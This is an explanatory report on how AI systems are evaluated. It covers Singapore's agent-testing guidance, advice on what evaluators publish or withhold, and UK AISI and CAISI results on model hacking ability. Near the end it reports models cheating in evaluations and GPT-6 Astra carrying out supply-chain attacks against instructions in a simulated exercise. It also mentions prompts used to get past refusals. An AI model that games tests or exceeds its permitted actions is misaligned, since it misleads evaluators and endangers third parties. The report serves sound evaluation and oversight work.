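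This test needs more than one kind of scoring. Simple rules can compare the payment log with the correct amount, check that the identity check came first, and detect a claimed refund missing from the log. An LLM judge can assess whether the agent explained its refusal correctly and politely, once the evaluator has validated the judge against human graders. Human experts decide disputed cases and those where a mistake would be serious. The institute recommends this kind of combination because people are the most reliable graders but too slow for large tests, while rules cannot interpret free text.

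For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting the answer into claims. In its example, a full answer to a question about returning headphones contains five facts: a refund is possible, the customer must return the headphones within 14 days, the customer pays for shipping, the company refunds the full price, and the refund takes 5 to 7 business days. If the agent replies that a refund is possible within 14 days and that the shop pays for shipping, two of its three claims are right, so precision is 67%. It gives two of the five facts, so completeness is 40%. IMDA notes that precision may matter more in a question-answering product, because users can ask again. But customers who have never heard of the shipping charge won't know to ask about it.

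To find the cause of a poor score, the evaluator can test the components one at a time, or switch one off and rerun the whole system. IMDA recommends component tests even after good results, because a system can give the right answer despite its search returning irrelevant documents.

### Where to set the pass mark

The shop then has to decide which results are good enough. According to IMDA, no pass mark suits every application, since a made-up fact does far more harm in medical advice than in a poem. Each organisation has to set its own pass mark, and should do so before testing so that it doesn't change the mark to suit the results. IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Institute describe two approaches.

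One is to name failures that are never acceptable, whatever the average score. IMDA calls these "hard gates". For the shop, they might include revealing another customer's address or making a payment to a stranger's account. If one occurs in the test, the developer has to fix the cause and test again.

This approach works well alongside an ordinary pass rate. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has about 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe, so a chatbot could give about 80 unsafe responses and still pass. The agencies accept this because most users are harmless and no chatbot resists every attack. However, a single serious failure, such as harmful specialist advice, still requires investigation.

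A system that passes a hard gate may still fail in unusual cases, as IMDA acknowledges. An agent that leaks nothing in 300 test attempts could still leak ten times a day in a shop that gets 1,000 similar attempts a day. If developers adjust the agent until it passes the 50 cases it had failed, they need new cases to find out whether they fixed the fault itself or only those 50 cases.

The other approach is to compare the system with something else, such as its previous version, a similar product or the people who do the work now. This gives the shop a standard where no absolute one exists, but that standard is low if the old version often paid the wrong customer. Similar products may have no published results.

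A comparison with people also needs enough cases. Suppose staff decide 94% of 500 refund requests correctly, and the agent decides 93% of another 500 correctly. The 95% interval for the agent's accuracy minus the staff's runs from about −4 to +2 points, so a shop that would accept a drop of at most two points can't yet conclude that the agent is good enough. Even if the agent is as accurate as staff, it may not carry the same risk. A false story that fools one employee may cause only one loss, but a trick that works on the agent can spread online and work hundreds of times in a night.

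IMDA also allows developers to base the pass mark on a quick trial, and to change it after the test if they can justify the change. For example, a shop might accept more mistakes because staff now approve large refunds, which is reasonable if the shop has tested the approval step. But if a developer sees a trial score of 88% and then sets the pass mark at 85%, the pass mark mainly reflects how the product already performs.

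### What happened in 17 real products

Singapore had tried external testing of real products before it wrote this guidance. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May they had brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed an AI application. The applications had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to examine the application, not just its model. About half of the organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were from eight other places, including the UK, the US and Germany.

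The report by the AI Verify Foundation counts the kinds of test in each case, and many cases used more than one:

| Kind of test | Cases out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual situations | 10 |
| Data written or collected for the application | 9 |
| Adversarial red-teaming | 7 |
| Ready-made benchmark | 5 |

Testers used benchmarks for risks that many products share, such as toxic content and insecure code, but not to check answers that came from a company's internal documents, because no public benchmark contains those documents. Participants in 13 cases said suitable data were hard to find. LLM judges and human reviewers each helped score 13 or 14 cases.

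At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve compared the final output with an expert's version. It also checked whether the model had extracted the right facts and whether the recommendation followed from them under the medical guideline. Ordinary code could do both intermediate checks, so the hospital depended less on an LLM judge. The checks also showed at which step an error had arisen. The foundation notes that a standard summary score may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless.

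The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test real products with moderate effort, in many cases 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the tests work. The organisers focused on the methods and did not seek access to the results, so the report cannot show how many serious faults the testers found. It also does not follow the products to see which faults the testers missed. Most tests used only a few hundred test cases.

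The participants were also volunteers, and companies with a dangerous product or little interest in testing had less reason to join. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, some for a limited group of users, and 12 had a person checking the output. Testers chose to use few benchmarks, and testing firms earn money from custom work. Alex Leung, a founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said in the Straits Times article *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that running generic data sets is a useful start but not enough. He may well be right, but the pilot did not compare how well generic and custom tests predict failures in use.

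A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The newer cases include a shop's chatbot that answers only from approved company documents. It is similar to the refund agent, but it can't pay refunds. Participants describe their methods publicly, but AI Verify Foundation and IMDA promise in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) that results will stay confidential between the tester and the company unless they agree otherwise. More cases will therefore show more about how people test, but not how safe the products are.

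### The better the fit, the harder the comparison

The more closely a test fits one setting, the harder it is to compare its score with scores from other settings. The pilot's customer-service chatbot for Malaysian clients had to avoid offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, and its score on those questions would be of little use to a shop in Germany. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists comparability as an unsolved problem.

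A difference in the mix of test cases is enough to reverse a ranking. Here two shops have each tested their own agent on their own cases:

| | Shop A's agent | Shop B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests handled correctly | 98% | 99% |
| Disputed requests handled correctly | 58% | 85% |
| Share of disputed requests in the test | 10% | 50% |
| Overall score | 94% | 92% |

Shop B's agent is better at both kinds of request but has the lower overall score, because Shop B tested it on more disputes. If the shops publish results for each kind, a reader can recalculate the overall scores for the same mix of requests. With 10% disputes, Shop B's agent would score 97.6%. Recalculating does not help if the shops define "disputed" differently, or if one has a simple returns policy and the other has a dozen exceptions.

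The conflict is less serious for a single buyer, because a shop choosing between two agents can test both on its own cases and get a result that is relevant and comparable. But regulators, insurers and researchers need to compare products across many companies, and they can rarely run every product themselves.

One remedy is to combine a common test with a local one. Both shops could test their agents on the same 100 invented orders under the same invented policy, and then on their own cases. IMDA is assembling core benchmarks for such common tests, on subjects such as Singapore's law and harmful content in South-East Asia, though many were still in development in January 2026. It offers none for bias in decisions or data leakage, which are among the risks that matter most for the refund agent, because these depend too much on the individual product.

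Standard methods could also help. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI systems. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) gives reproducible and comparable results as the standard's aim. Reproducibility and comparability are different goals. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers of the same system to reach the same outcome, and a detailed standard could make that more likely. It would not make a refund agent's score of 94% comparable with a medical chatbot's 94%, even if both testers followed every rule.

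Accreditation gives buyers some assurance about the tester. Chee reports that on 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive announced the first five accredited firms, all of which had been testers in the pilot. The scheme assesses a firm's technical competence, track record and finances. But AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that differences in deployment, and risks from connecting a product to other companies' systems, fall outside the defined scope of an assessment. Those are among the main reasons to test a complete system, so a buyer has good reason to ask the firm what it left out.

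IMDA also released a starter kit for agents on the same day. It covers the tools an agent used, the information it saw, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee reports that government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI helped develop it. Evaluators who follow it may at least examine the same aspects of an agent's run, even if their scores remain hard to compare.

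### After release

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The shop may change its policy, the developer may release a new model version, and customers may discover a trick no tester thought of. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore considers monitoring after release essential. It suggests using the original test to build a set of cases for retesting, and to decide how often to retest and what should raise an alarm. The shop could rerun those cases whenever it changes the model, the policy or the payment tool.

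A weekly alarm can catch abuse that a daily alarm misses. If the agent has 1,000 conversations a day and normally issues a refund in 5% of them, the shop will see about 50 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of about 7. A daily alarm set at 71, three standard deviations above the average, would almost never go off by chance. But if ten people a day start to use a new trick, refunds rise to only about 60 a day, too few to set off the alarm. At €80 each, the extra refunds would cost the shop €24,000 in a month. A weekly alarm, also set three standard deviations above the average, would go off at about 405 refunds. It would probably catch the trick in its first full week, when the shop would expect about 420.

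Counting refunds does not reveal the customers the agent wrongly refused, since many of them will give up without complaining. To find them, the shop would have to read a random sample of refusals. It would also need sufficiently detailed logs, which the AI Verify Foundation points out not every application keeps. Finding a failure afterwards may be acceptable for a wrong refund of €80, but it is too late to protect a customer whose address the agent has given to a violent former partner.

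## 2026: what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold

Under the Network's principle of transparency, evaluators should publish enough detail for others to repeat a test, but some tests contain questions about weapons, and any published question may end up in a model's training data. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute addressed this conflict in a July 2026 post published by ISED. The post makes publishing the default, but much of it is about exceptions, although UK AISI describes it as "a case for maximum transparency".

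### What every report should contain

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model can break into computer systems. It has 300 unpublished tasks and 40 prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. ISED wants every report to cover at least five subjects, which for this test might look like this:

| Subject | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Intent | To find out whether a criminal with little training could use the model to attack a small company |
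| Method | 300 tasks in five areas of hacking, graded by a script; two people read 60 transcripts |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, system prompt, tools, token limit |
| Limits and uncertainty | 62% of tasks solved, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 67%; no tasks on industrial equipment |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer gave free access for ten days and read a draft |

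ISED asks for the most detail on method. It says evaluators should give the equation or code behind a score, the prompt and version of any LLM judge, the instructions for human graders, and how much people checked automatic scores. They should also explain why these methods suit the purpose.

ISED wants evaluators to report the languages and kinds of task in a test set, whether the set is public, and when it was written. The date matters because correct answers can change, as with ISED's example, "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" It also matters in the hacking test. Dozens of websites may now describe a software flaw that nobody had written about when the institute created the task, and a model that has read them needs less skill to exploit it.

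ISED also thinks disclosure should be proportionate to a system's possible impact and risk. This is hard to apply to dangerous models, because they need the fullest reporting, but evaluating them also produces the most material that is unsafe to publish. ISED proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail.

### What to withhold, and from whom

Evaluators should consider withholding dangerous content, such as detailed answers on how to make a weapon. The same applies to findings from adversarial testing, which could serve as instructions for misusing a model, and to test items that would lose their value if developers trained on them. The possible readers are the public, trusted bodies such as governments and members of the Network, and the developers or owners of the system. For the hacking test, a division along these lines would make sense:

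| Material | Public | Trusted institutes | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 tasks | Topics, origin and a few invented examples | All tasks, after vetting | Same as the public |
| Prompts that got past refusals | Number tried and success rate | Full prompts | Full prompts |
| Settings and overall scores | In full | In full | In full |

The developer needs the successful attack prompts to repair its safeguards, but should not get the test tasks. If it trained on the tasks, even by accident, the institute could not use them to test the next model. Transcripts contain both the attack and the task, so the institute could remove the task from each transcript, or demonstrate the attacks on a few tasks that it is willing to give up. If the institute tests the model on the developer's servers, it also needs an agreement on data retention, since every task passes through them.

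ISED advises evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the information they release. For example, an institute can report that 31 of 40 prompts worked without revealing much about how to attack the model, but adding that nearly all 31 used the same cover story would reveal the method.

Some material becomes safer to publish with time. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish the details once it is fixed. ISED does not discuss delayed publication, but an institute could treat successful prompts the same way. Before publishing a prompt, it would have to check other models, because a prompt that no longer works on one may still work on another.

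### Private tests are harder to check

Withholding the tasks prevents contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Suppose another evaluator tests the same model on its own hacking tasks and gets 48% instead of 62%. Its tasks may be harder or its token limit lower, or one of the two tests may contain a fault. Nobody could tell which from a short public description. Even on a public mathematics test, the teams in the Network's first joint exercise had to share code and logs to explain a gap between their results.

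Publishing tasks also makes their faults easier to find. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. An agent that solved a task and was confident of its answer could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers left out the tasks with known errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

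The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to release transcripts. Transcripts from τ-bench showed them that the most common safety failure for every model was an incorrect charge or refund, which they could not have learned from the final scores. The NIST draft on benchmark testing includes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the researchers urged NIST to call it a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluations of agents. This is reasonable for simulated customer service, where a transcript contains little that could hurt anyone. But transcripts from the hacking test would contain working attacks, so evaluators could share them only with vetted readers.

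For material that must stay private, ISED recommends publishing metadata and a description of how the evaluator created and validated the data. Useful metadata for the hacking test would include how long human experts needed for each task. If the median was 20 minutes, readers would know that a score of 62% does not show the ability to carry out an attack that takes weeks. But metadata can't reveal a fault that the evaluator overlooked.

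ISED also suggests publishing synthetic examples, which resemble the real tasks but are safe to publish. They show readers what kind of work the model had to do. But the evaluator may choose examples that are clearer or more realistic than the real tasks. A second institute with access to both could check whether the examples are typical.

Replication by another institute is a much stronger check. If the second institute runs the same 300 tasks and gets 60%, the first institute's procedure was probably sound. If it then writes its own 300 tasks from the same description and the model solves only 45%, the original result depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Both steps are necessary, because rerunning the same tasks with the same answer key would repeat any error in the key. But every extra copy of the tasks increases the risk of a leak, and institutes that use the same software and guidance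 may overlook the same faults.

Software may reduce the need for copies. CAISI is working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI without exposing private data. OpenMined's program PySyft lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov. With such a tool, the second institute could send its code to the first and receive only the results. It could then check the calculations but not judge the quality of tasks it couldn't read.

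A simpler safeguard is to publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Auditors could later confirm that they had received the same tasks the institute used for its published score.

### How many items to hold back

ISED proposes that evaluators publish some of a benchmark's items and withhold the rest. A model's score on the withheld items is free of contamination, and if the model does much better on the published items, it may have seen them in training. The evaluator has to split the items at random, because publishing the easier ones would produce the same gap without any contamination.

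How large the gap has to be depends on the share withheld. With N items in total, a share h held back, and a true score of p on both parts, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{hN}+\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-h)N}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N\,h(1-h)}}$$

For 1,000 items and a true score of 80%, the margins at 95% confidence are:

| Share withheld | Items anyone can inspect | Margin for the withheld score | Margin for the gap |
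|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 7.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 20% | 800 | 5.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 50% | 500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 2.6 points | 8.3 points |

Withholding half the items is best for detecting contamination, because h(1 − h), where h is the share withheld, is then largest. An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate uncontaminated score should withhold more. Outside researchers looking for faulty questions would prefer the evaluator to withhold less. Evaluators would therefore disagree about the right share even with perfect statistics, and ISED describes the question as open and actively debated.

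Comparing scores on published and withheld items may also understate contamination, because developers can use the published items to generate similar ones and train on those. Suppose a model would have scored 70% without such training, but after training on the published items and many variations of them, it scores 95% on the published part and 85% on the withheld part. The ten-point gap indicates some contamination, but it doesn't show that training also raised the withheld score by 15 points. ISED concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the items.

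Part of that 15-point rise might reflect a real gain in ability, since practising on similar problems can teach a general skill. An evaluator would need to test this with new items written by other people in a different style. Knowing how much of the rise usually carries over to such items would help evaluators decide how many items to publish.

Some precautions against training on benchmark questions are weaker than they look. Many benchmark makers include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string or if a developer doesn't search for it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions another option, which is to publish the questions and keep only the answers private. Readers can then judge whether the questions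 are relevant, but a developer can still get answers by paying experts or using a stronger model.

NIST has chosen near-complete secrecy for its AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which models must process "blind data". According to Defense One (2026), the programme is voluntary and begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's road map describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, then a first phase that adds very little. Such a small start can't yet show how well the approach works. Outsiders will also have to trust that NIST's images suit the purpose and have correct labels.

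### The argument over report templates

A standard form could make it harder to leave out inconvenient details, but in February UK AISI reported no consensus on how flexible the form should be. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more and points to one by CAISI as an example. The NIST draft, which contains CAISI's broader advice on reporting, recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals.

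The main benefit of such a form is that it helps readers compare results. In the example with scores of 62% and 48%, a field for the token limit might show that one evaluator allowed 10 million tokens per attempt and the other 2.5 million. The scores would still not be comparable, but readers would have a likely explanation for the gap and would know which test to repeat. If one evaluator had left the field blank, readers would know to ask for the limit.

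A reporting form for benchmarks works badly for other tests. In red-teaming, testers change their approach as they learn, so a success rate with a confidence interval may mean little. Readers need to know how many testers took part, what skills they had, how long they spent, and the worst result they found. For a human uplift study, readers need to know how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. A single form with fields for all of this would be mostly empty for any one test.

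ISED warns that overly rigid rules could also encourage gaming. If a form includes the question "Did people check the LLM judge?", a firm that checked five of 3,000 answers can truthfully write "yes". Asking how many answers people checked, how they chose them and how many errors they found would make such gaming harder. But if customers compare firms by how many fields each one completes, firms have a reason to fill every field with standard phrases, or to avoid tests that don't fit the form.

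NIST has met similar problems in its work on documentation for data sets and models. In the outline for its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation* (2025), NIST found that it could hardly advise on individual fields without first discussing who the documentation is for and how an organisation produces it. The outline also covers which fields to require, recommend or only suggest. A later draft, NIST AI 300-1, has sections on the trade-offs between informativeness and other qualities, including what NIST calls judiciousness and freshness. Freshness matters for evaluations too, since a long report on a model that changes every month may soon be out of date.

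A similar approach could settle much of the argument over evaluation reports. Every report would cover ISED's five subjects, plus additional fields for the type of test. Evaluators could leave a field blank if they gave a reason, such as that the answer would reveal a working attack. Institutes would still have to agree on the additional fields, and someone would have to add new ones as methods change.

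### Who gives the evaluator access

ISED includes conflicts of interest on its minimum list but gives them only a short paragraph and leaves them out of the post's key takeaways. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer and their own interests in the evaluation, so that readers can consider possible bias and the need for more independent tests. For a government institute, this relationship often includes the access it needs to test at all.

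CAISI's agreements with developers give it privileged access to models before and after release and provide for results to be shared confidentially, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Singapore's sandbox for commercial products also keeps results confidential by default.

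Critics can point out that an institute that relies on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to criticize the current one less. The developer can also affect the findings by limiting access, without asking for changes to the report. An institute given three days has less time for elicitation and may miss an ability it would have found in three weeks. The low score would then look more reassuring than it should, so a report should state how long the institute had access.

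A developer's control over publication can mislead the public even if every report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and finds serious weaknesses in eight. The developers allow it to publish ten of the 12 favourable reports but only two of the eight unfavourable ones. Readers will see weaknesses in two of 12 models, or 17%, when the true share is 40%. An institute could reduce this problem by agreeing on publication before testing and by keeping a public list of all its tests, including those with confidential results.

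The institutes' best reply is that they would know much less without agreements with developers. They could test a closed model only after its release and with its safeguards on, when refusals can hide what it can do. Confidentiality also gives the developer time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it. Digital Watch reports that CAISI's agreements are meant to support voluntary product improvements, and that its director, Chris Fall, considers independent and rigorous measurement essential to understanding advanced AI. These are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret for a time, but weaker reasons to keep secret that a test took place or how long it lasted.

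Open models avoid some of these problems because anyone can download and test them without the developer's help. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. But a government's own interests can influence its evaluations, and CAISI's stated mission includes representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. That gives readers a reason to check whether CAISI used the same tasks, token limits and elicitation effort for Chinese and American models. It does not make CAISI's measurements wrong, and outsiders can repeat many tests on open models themselves. ISED asks evaluators to signal any potential conflict of interest, so a government institute with a mandate like CAISI's should disclose it in its reports.

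## 2025 and 2026: how institutes qualify their published results

Many of the most detailed results that government institutes published in 2026 concern hacking. Each supports a claim about certain models under certain conditions, and the claim can be false if readers leave out those conditions.

### A simulated company that nobody defends

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test of whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a company's network, and not only solve isolated hacking tasks. A full attack on the simulated network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best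 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Unlike a well-defended company, The Last Ones has no software that blocks common attacks and no staff who investigate alarms. It also doesn't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm that might end a real attack. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could "at least" attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

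The words "at least" reflect a general point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A success proves that a model has an ability, which sets a lower bound, but it is unclear how far that ability carries over to other settings. A failure proves less. For example, Mythos Preview did not finish UK AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test gave little information about how it would attack the equipment.

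In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With only ten attempts each, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 31% to 83% for the newer version and 11% to 60% for the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also showed progress by finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a report that gives only a model's name may not identify which version the institute tested.

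A model's score can also change between reports by more than the gap between two models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores on UK AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. In April the institute had given Mythos Preview 73%. That 4.4-point difference, which may reflect a change in the set of tasks or attempts, is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

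UK AISI is most explicit about its conditions when it reports time horizons. For example, it explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test and the model runs in UK AISI's own set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task. It could not be as precise about the newest models, because only six of the test's tasks take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

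The trend is better supported than the latest figures. In February, UK AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, its estimate had been eight months as recently as November 2025. It also says that the trend does not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems.

### A harder network, still without a security team

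UK AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulation with stronger defences, and published the results on 1 December. According to the abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security experts had reviewed the design of the simulated company network, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the test conditions, and the journalist Vishal Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

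| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attack path | 32 steps | None |
| Automated defences | None | Several, including protection software on the machines |
| Security team | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside, but a fault gave the models access to internal systems |
| Complete attacks | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

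Twelve successes in 12 runs give a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, but the difference between the two Astra models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. The test conditions limit the result more than the number of runs does. Because of the fault in the starting point, the test measures what the models can do from inside a network without a password, not whether they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

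Some of the other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. There were no cloud services, which most companies now use, and no staff to respond to the attack. But the models might have done better with a larger budget, a better scaffold or a person guiding the agent. A careless company's real network may also be less secure than the simulation. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do in this network, but neither an upper nor a lower bound on the danger to companies in general.

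The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the result to advise organisations to reassess their risks, fix weaknesses within hours and take outdated systems offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organization today". The advice fits the evidence, since these precautions make sense even if the simulation is only roughly realistic.

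The magazine itself went further and wrote that the tests showed the OpenAI models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but UK AISI tested three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* simplifies in a similar way by giving the time of the fastest run. The article explains that the median was about 15 hours.

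### What a lag of four to seven months means

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how far two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trail the best closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and also ran them on its simulated networks. It then matched each model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

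On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These two gaps give UK AISI's headline lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. The headline figure understates V4-Pro's lag. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for hacking at the time. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

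The number of months by which open models lag closed ones depends on when companies release models as well as on how good the models are. By June, developers of closed models had released Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. The lag behind these two models can be measured only when an open model matches them, and the institute warns that its estimate does not predict when that will happen.

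UK AISI also says its hacking results can't be used to infer how far open models lag in other abilities. A model four months behind on cyberattacks could be a year behind in biology, or level with the best. The institute may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The estimate was meant to show how long defenders have to prepare before criminals can use similar abilities without a developer's safeguards, so if the lag is shorter than measured, defenders have less time than estimated.

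### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks, and announced that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common method for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

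The comparison of safeguards has a design weakness. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers, from the published weights, but could reach the closed American models only through their developers' services, which may add filters. Such filters may explain part of the gap. This matters less to someone who plans to download DeepSeek's weights and run them without filters. gpt-oss is the better reference for a fair comparison of the training itself, because its weights are public too.

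The choice of measures also affected the overall finding. CAISI counted how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, a test that cannot detect bias in favour of other governments. The White House's AI Action Plan had, however, directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for alignment with the party's positions. CAISI also measured adoption, which reflects price, marketing and trade policy and so belongs more in a market study than in an evaluation. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates", a much wider claim than 19 benchmarks can support.

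CAISI and UK AISI reached different findings on cost, and both can be right because they compared different models at different prices. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. UK AISI found the Chinese models far cheaper. An attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The result depends on whether the American model is small and cheap or large and expensive, so a claim that one country's models are cheaper means little without the names of the models and the task.

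In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In its one-line summary, UK AISI calls the assessment preliminary and claims only that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models at hacking. This claim is narrower than CAISI's 2025 claim and easier to check.

### Three time horizons for one model

A scoring rule can change a result more than any of these conditions. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate (UK AISI uses 80%). The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

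The figures differ so much because evaluators calculate a horizon by fitting a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths. A simple version of the curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the success rate on tasks that take a person t hours, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 55% success rate on eight-hour tasks, 71 hours to 79%, and 270 hours to 89%. The success rate rises by about 34 points while the horizon becomes 24 times as long. When success falls slowly with length, a modest change in the scores moves the point where the curve crosses 50% a long way.

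CAISI corrects for cheating in two ways, discarding the runs or counting them as failures, and the resulting horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of six. Neither correction suits every purpose. An employer who wants honest work has reason to count cheating as failure, but that may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the shortcut would also work outside the test, and exploiting a flaw in an automatic grader usually would not. Until the evaluator has removed the shortcut and rerun the tasks, publishing all three figures is more honest than choosing one.

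In July UK AISI reported the same problem as METR, having found cheating in every one of its evaluations of cyber ability.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026 UK AISI studied GPT-6 Astra's propensity to attack targets without permission during a simulated hacking exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The first two percentages would match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, the intervals would be 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, and the difference is probably not due to chance.

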